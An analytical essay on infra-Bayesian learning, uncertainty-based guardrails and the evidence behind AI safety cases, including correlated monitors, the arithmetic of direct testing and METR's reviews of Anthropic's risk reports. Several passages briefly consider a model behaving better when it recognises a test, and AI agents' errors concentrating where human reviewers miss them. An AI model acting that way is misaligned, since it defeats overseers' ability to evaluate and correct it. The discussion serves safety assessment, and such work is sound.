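Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, weakens the realizability assumption. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. Formally, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner judges each action by its lowest expected value over the set.

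Suppose a learner can bet on each toss of a coin, winning or losing 1, or stay out. Every even-numbered toss lands heads, but the odd-numbered ones follow a rule too complicated for the learner to represent. Every complete hypothesis available to the learner is therefore false, but a partial hypothesis can still be true, such as "even tosses land heads, and odd tosses could follow any pattern." The policy with the best worst-case earnings is to bet on heads for even tosses and skip the odd ones, which earns an average of 0.5 per toss however the odd tosses land.

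The truth must still lie within one of the learner's sets. If even-numbered tosses land heads only 90% of the time, the hypothesis above is false. A wider set, in which the chance of heads on even-numbered tosses is at least 80%, contains the truth but guarantees only 0.3 per toss. A set that allows every possibility always contains the truth but guarantees nothing. The width of the set serves the same purpose as the misspecification bound M.

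The learner does not need to know in advance which of its sets contains the truth. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that, for a broad family of repeated choices, the learner's total shortfall grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the shortfall per round approaches zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the result of only one recommended action in each situation.

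*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that these guarantees compare the learner with the value that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case, not with the best possible result. If the odd-numbered tosses all land tails, someone who knew this could earn 1 per toss, but the learner is guaranteed only 0.5. Worst-case planning can also make an agent avoid useful risks, because it gives full weight to the worst distribution in the set, however implausible that distribution seems.

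Computation is another obstacle, which Kosoy's 2024 analysis leaves out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) puts the theory into practice, but only in a finite setting far simpler than the world in which a general-purpose AI would act.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that guardrails could also replace a single estimate of the probability of harm with a range, and use the top of that range to choose between deploying an answer, abstaining and deferring. With a limit of 10%, a system could deploy an answer if the range was 1–5% and defer to a human if it was 1–40%. But if the true risk is 60% and the range stops at 5%, the system will still deploy the answer.

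## How much can a safety case rest on a model's own uncertainty?

A safety case can use a model's own uncertainty to warn of possible errors and to decide which outputs people should review first. That uncertainty alone can't show that undetected errors are rare, because the model makes many of them confidently. To set an upper limit on risk, the case needs labeled examples from actual use or an assumption its authors are willing to defend.

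### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) proposed them for the most capable general-purpose models.

A safety case divides one broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works with the claim that deploying a system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it, that the system would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence might include the system's results on hacking tasks.

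This is an *inability* argument, a claim that the system cannot do the harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes three others. A *control* argument is that safeguards would stop the system, a *trustworthiness* argument is that the system would not cause harm even if it could, and a *deference* argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. A model's self-assessment often supports control arguments, for example when a monitor flags doubtful outputs, and it is the main evidence in a deference argument.

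Developers and governments now use such arguments, though not always under that name. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework provides for safety case reviews before the company releases models that reach certain capability levels. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send regulators a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. Anthropic publishes risk reports, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviews them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR (2026) similarly reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

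In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

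There is no standard for how much confidence a frontier AI safety case needs. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a fragment with seven components needs 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. The 0.7% doubt about each component adds up to 4.9% across all seven. By the same arithmetic, a case with 50 components would need 99.9% confidence in each. Adding the doubts is cautious because the total doubt can't exceed their sum, however they are related.

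But the sum includes only the doubts that someone has listed. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars. One of Fauriat's examples is the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers gave too little weight to how the rubber seals would behave at temperatures outside the tested range. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for such missing doubts.

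They also propose using language models as the experts who estimate the probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but copies of one model can agree on a figure because they all make the same mistake.

### A system that hands over when unsure

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to answer 100,000 questions a year about drug doses. The safety case is that the system passes questions to a human when it is unsure, so few errors should reach patients. On test questions, 1% of the system's answers were wrong, and it flagged 90% of the wrong ones. The developer therefore expects 1,000 wrong answers a year. Humans would correct 900 of them and the other 100 would reach patients, a residual error rate of 0.1%.

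This assumes that the flag works as well in use as it did in the test. But suppose that 40% of the errors in use are shared errors, which every copy of the model makes with full confidence, perhaps because most of its training texts give an outdated dose. The flag misses all 400 of these errors and 60 of the other 600, so 460 wrong answers reach patients. The residual error rate is then 0.46%, almost five times the claimed figure.

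In general, if e is the error rate, u the share of errors that the flag never sees, and c the share of the remaining errors that it catches, then

residual error rate = e × [u + (1 − u)(1 − c)]

| Share of errors the flag never sees, u | Residual if it catches 90% of the rest | Residual if it catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 0.21% |
| 40% | 0.46% | 0.41% |
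| 60% | 0.64% | 0.60% |

If there are no unseen errors, the better flag reduces the residual error rate tenfold. If 40% of errors are unseen, it reduces the rate by only about an eighth. Like the misspecification bound M, the unseen share cannot be determined from the flag's own output, so a developer who wants to state a residual error rate has to assume or measure that share.

A test can easily make the share of undetected errors look smaller than it is. If the developer takes the answer key from the same outdated textbooks that misled the model, the test marks their shared errors as correct. The developer may also build the test from mistakes that an earlier flag caught, which leaves out the mistakes it missed.

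Training on flagged errors can also make the flagged errors less representative of all errors. Suppose the developer's retraining cuts the 600 visible errors to 60 but leaves the 400 shared ones, for a total of 460. If the developer still assumes that the flag catches 90% of errors, it will expect 46 to reach patients, but 406 will. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in safety research by AI agents, where optimisation pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

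The argument also assumes that the humans correct every flagged error. If they miss a tenth, the claimed residual error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, and the rate with shared errors rises from 0.46% to 0.51%.

A random check of 3,000 unflagged answers would expose the problem. An auditor with reliable answers should find about 3 errors if the developer is right, and about 14 if 40% of errors are unseen. Checking only flagged answers, even all of them for years, would show the hospital how often a flag is false but not how many errors go unflagged.

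### Two checks that miss the same errors

Safety cases often add a second check. If each of two checks misses 1% of errors, it is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that they miss only 0.01% together. But this is correct only if their misses are independent. If each check misses a share m of errors and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

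With m = 1% and r = 0.5, both checks miss about 0.5% of errors. This is fifty times the claimed figure, so the second check catches only half of the errors that the first misses. Even at r = 0.01, the checks together miss twice as many errors as claimed, and at r = 0.1 they miss eleven times as many. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.26 between models from different families, at which two such checks would both miss about 0.27% of errors.

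Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models. A common idea for safety-critical systems was to have separate teams write programs for the same task and combine the programs' outputs by vote. For *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs.

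Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. On average, any two programs failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if failures were independent, even though the correlation between their failures was only about 0.02. Failures were so rare that even this small correlation accounted for nearly all the joint failures.

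From the published counts, one can calculate that a majority vote of three programs would still have failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often. A safety case that claimed the larger improvement would have overstated the benefit of voting by a factor of more than 30.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never speak to each other still tend to fail on the same ones. Write θ(x) for the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Even if two programs fail independently on each given input, the probability that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals

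(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than multiplication suggests.

A correlation of 0.5 between two checks could arise in the same way. Suppose 2% of a model's errors are so subtle that each check misses half of them, and both checks catch everything else. Each check then misses 1% of all errors, and both miss the same quarter of the subtle ones, or 0.5% of all errors. This can happen even if the designers built the checks entirely separately.

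Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989 that if two checks use deliberately different methods, and the errors that are hard for one are easy for the other, fewer errors can get past both than if the checks were independent. For example, one check might read a program's code for mistakes while another runs the program and inspects its output. The developer has to measure whether the two checks really miss different errors, but this takes fairly little testing. Among 1,000 known errors that are typical of actual use, two checks with a correlation of 0.5 should both miss about five, while independent checks would most likely have no misses in common.

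### Testing for failures directly

A developer can avoid assumptions about flags and correlations by testing the whole system, including its checks and human reviewers. In the earlier audit, 3,000 answers without a mistake supported an error rate below 1 in 1,000. A limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many trials, so after 30,000 independent trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This claim holds whatever causes the failures and however well the model judges its own certainty.

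If a pharmacist needs 20 minutes to check each answer, checking 30,000 answers takes 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work. A single failure raises the number of answers needed to about 47,000. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million answers with no failures. Aviation authorities use a far stricter target, about one in a billion flight hours, for failures that could destroy an airliner. Testing to that target would take three billion flight hours, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft.

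The test also supports the claim only if the trials resemble actual use, the graders can recognise a failure, and the system stays the same afterwards. Developers of frontier models often release a new version within months, and strictly speaking each version needs its own test. The result would also be invalid if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Developers cannot test for catastrophic failures by waiting to see whether one happens.

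Direct testing works best for errors that are moderately rare and not too harmful. For rarer or more serious failures, a safety case has to rely partly on arguments about why the system would not fail, and those arguments need their own evidence.

### What self-assessment can support

A model's self-assessment can still do useful work in a safety case if the case claims no more than it can support.

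| Use of the model's self-assessment | What the case may conclude | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Something may be wrong, so someone should investigate | Labels, to learn how many alarms are false |
| Ranking cases for review | People should check these outputs first | Labels, to confirm that the ranking works on such cases |
| Setting a lower limit on ignorance | Some answers must be wrong | Nothing, if the answers contradict each other |
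| Setting an upper limit on risk | Errors are rarer than a stated rate | Labels from actual use, or an assumption about unseen errors |

Ranking is probably the most useful of these in daily work, and it remains useful even when the system fails to flag a large share of errors. Suppose the hospital's system flags 2,000 of its 100,000 answers, and 540 of those are wrong. If a pharmacist has time to check 1,000 answers, she would find about 270 errors by checking flagged answers, but only about 10 by checking answers at random. The hospital should therefore use the flag, even though it misses 460 errors. In its safety case, the hospital can report the errors the pharmacist finds, but it can't claim that few remain.

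A safety case should also give more weight to a model's warnings than to their absence. As with ensembles, if two copies of the model give different doses for the same patient, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both could still be wrong. Similarly, a human has good reason to look when a system defers, but when it acts, that shows only that its own hypotheses gave it no reason to stop.

Jiménez and colleagues would allow current estimates of epistemic uncertainty in safety-critical decisions only if developers acknowledge the estimates' limitations and end users fully understand them. That may be enough for alarms and rankings, but it is not enough for an upper limit on risk, because people can know that an estimate leaves out shared errors without knowing how large those errors are.

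### Does partial evidence add up?

A natural reply is that no single piece of evidence has to be conclusive. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, argues that no metric is perfect but different metrics can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues likewise suggest that it might be easier to be confident in a claim if several diverse arguments supported it.

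How much several pieces of evidence strengthen a safety case depends on whether they could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a safety case cites five tests. A safe system would pass all of them, and an unsafe system would pass each with a probability of one quarter. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes all five about once in a thousand times, so the results favour safety by about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a flaw that lets an unsafe system pass every test, such as the system being able to recognise when it is being tested. The results then favour safety by only about 20 to 1. Adding a hundred more tests with the same flaw cannot raise this above 20 to 1, but adding one test without the flaw, which an unsafe system would also pass with a probability of one quarter, would raise it to nearly 80 to 1.

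The reply is therefore right only when the pieces of evidence can fail in different ways, rather than through a shared weakness. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that if AI agents do much of the research behind a safety case, their shared weights, data and training may make their errors more correlated than those of human researchers. The paper warns that developers could combine even correct research into an overconfident assessment.

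Shared errors do more damage in some parts of a safety case than in others. If a claim needs all of its supporting claims to be true, adding up the doubts about each one already covers the worst case, however their errors are related. If a claim has two supporting arguments and either would be enough on its own, a common error can defeat both. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong. Both are wrong 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5.5% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

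### Anthropic's progress, measured from inside and outside

Anthropic, for example, publishes figures on how much AI speeds up its own research. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their computing power. Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) also reported the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

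If a model misjudges what counts as leading a project, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of ratings, and averaging them will not remove it. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, so the 26% could be too high. Such a bias is less likely to explain the growth since February, because if the ratings overstated the true share by a factor of two in both months, the true share would still have grown by the same factor. But the ratings may not have been equally generous in both months if a newer model did the later rating. People would have to rate a random sample of the same work to find out.

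The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines models' benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

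This confidence interval, like any other, depends on the model behind it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Some reasonable analyses therefore give estimates below the 95% interval. METR allowed for this in its overall judgement and wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

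The two measurements could mislead for different reasons. Training aimed at benchmarks would inflate METR's index but not the ratings of who led the work, and generous ratings would not affect benchmark scores. Together they are better evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research than either alone. They are not fully independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's data. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is especially hard to assess from the public version.

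A third piece of evidence adds less than it seems to. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the pace of progress, and notes that this fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The calculation assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, it would take only about three to five times as much. The staff reports may also have the same calibration problem that METR saw in the earlier survey.

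These figures matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven progress of twice the earlier pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

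To show that the acceleration was below two, Anthropic needed an upper limit below two, not just a central estimate slightly below it. The upper limit of METR's later interval is 2.8. Early in November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A stricter rule would treat such a threshold as crossed unless the developer can show otherwise. Under that rule, Anthropic would probably have crossed it in August.

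Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. With that access, the evaluators could rate a random sample of Claude's work and measure how far off Claude's own ratings are.
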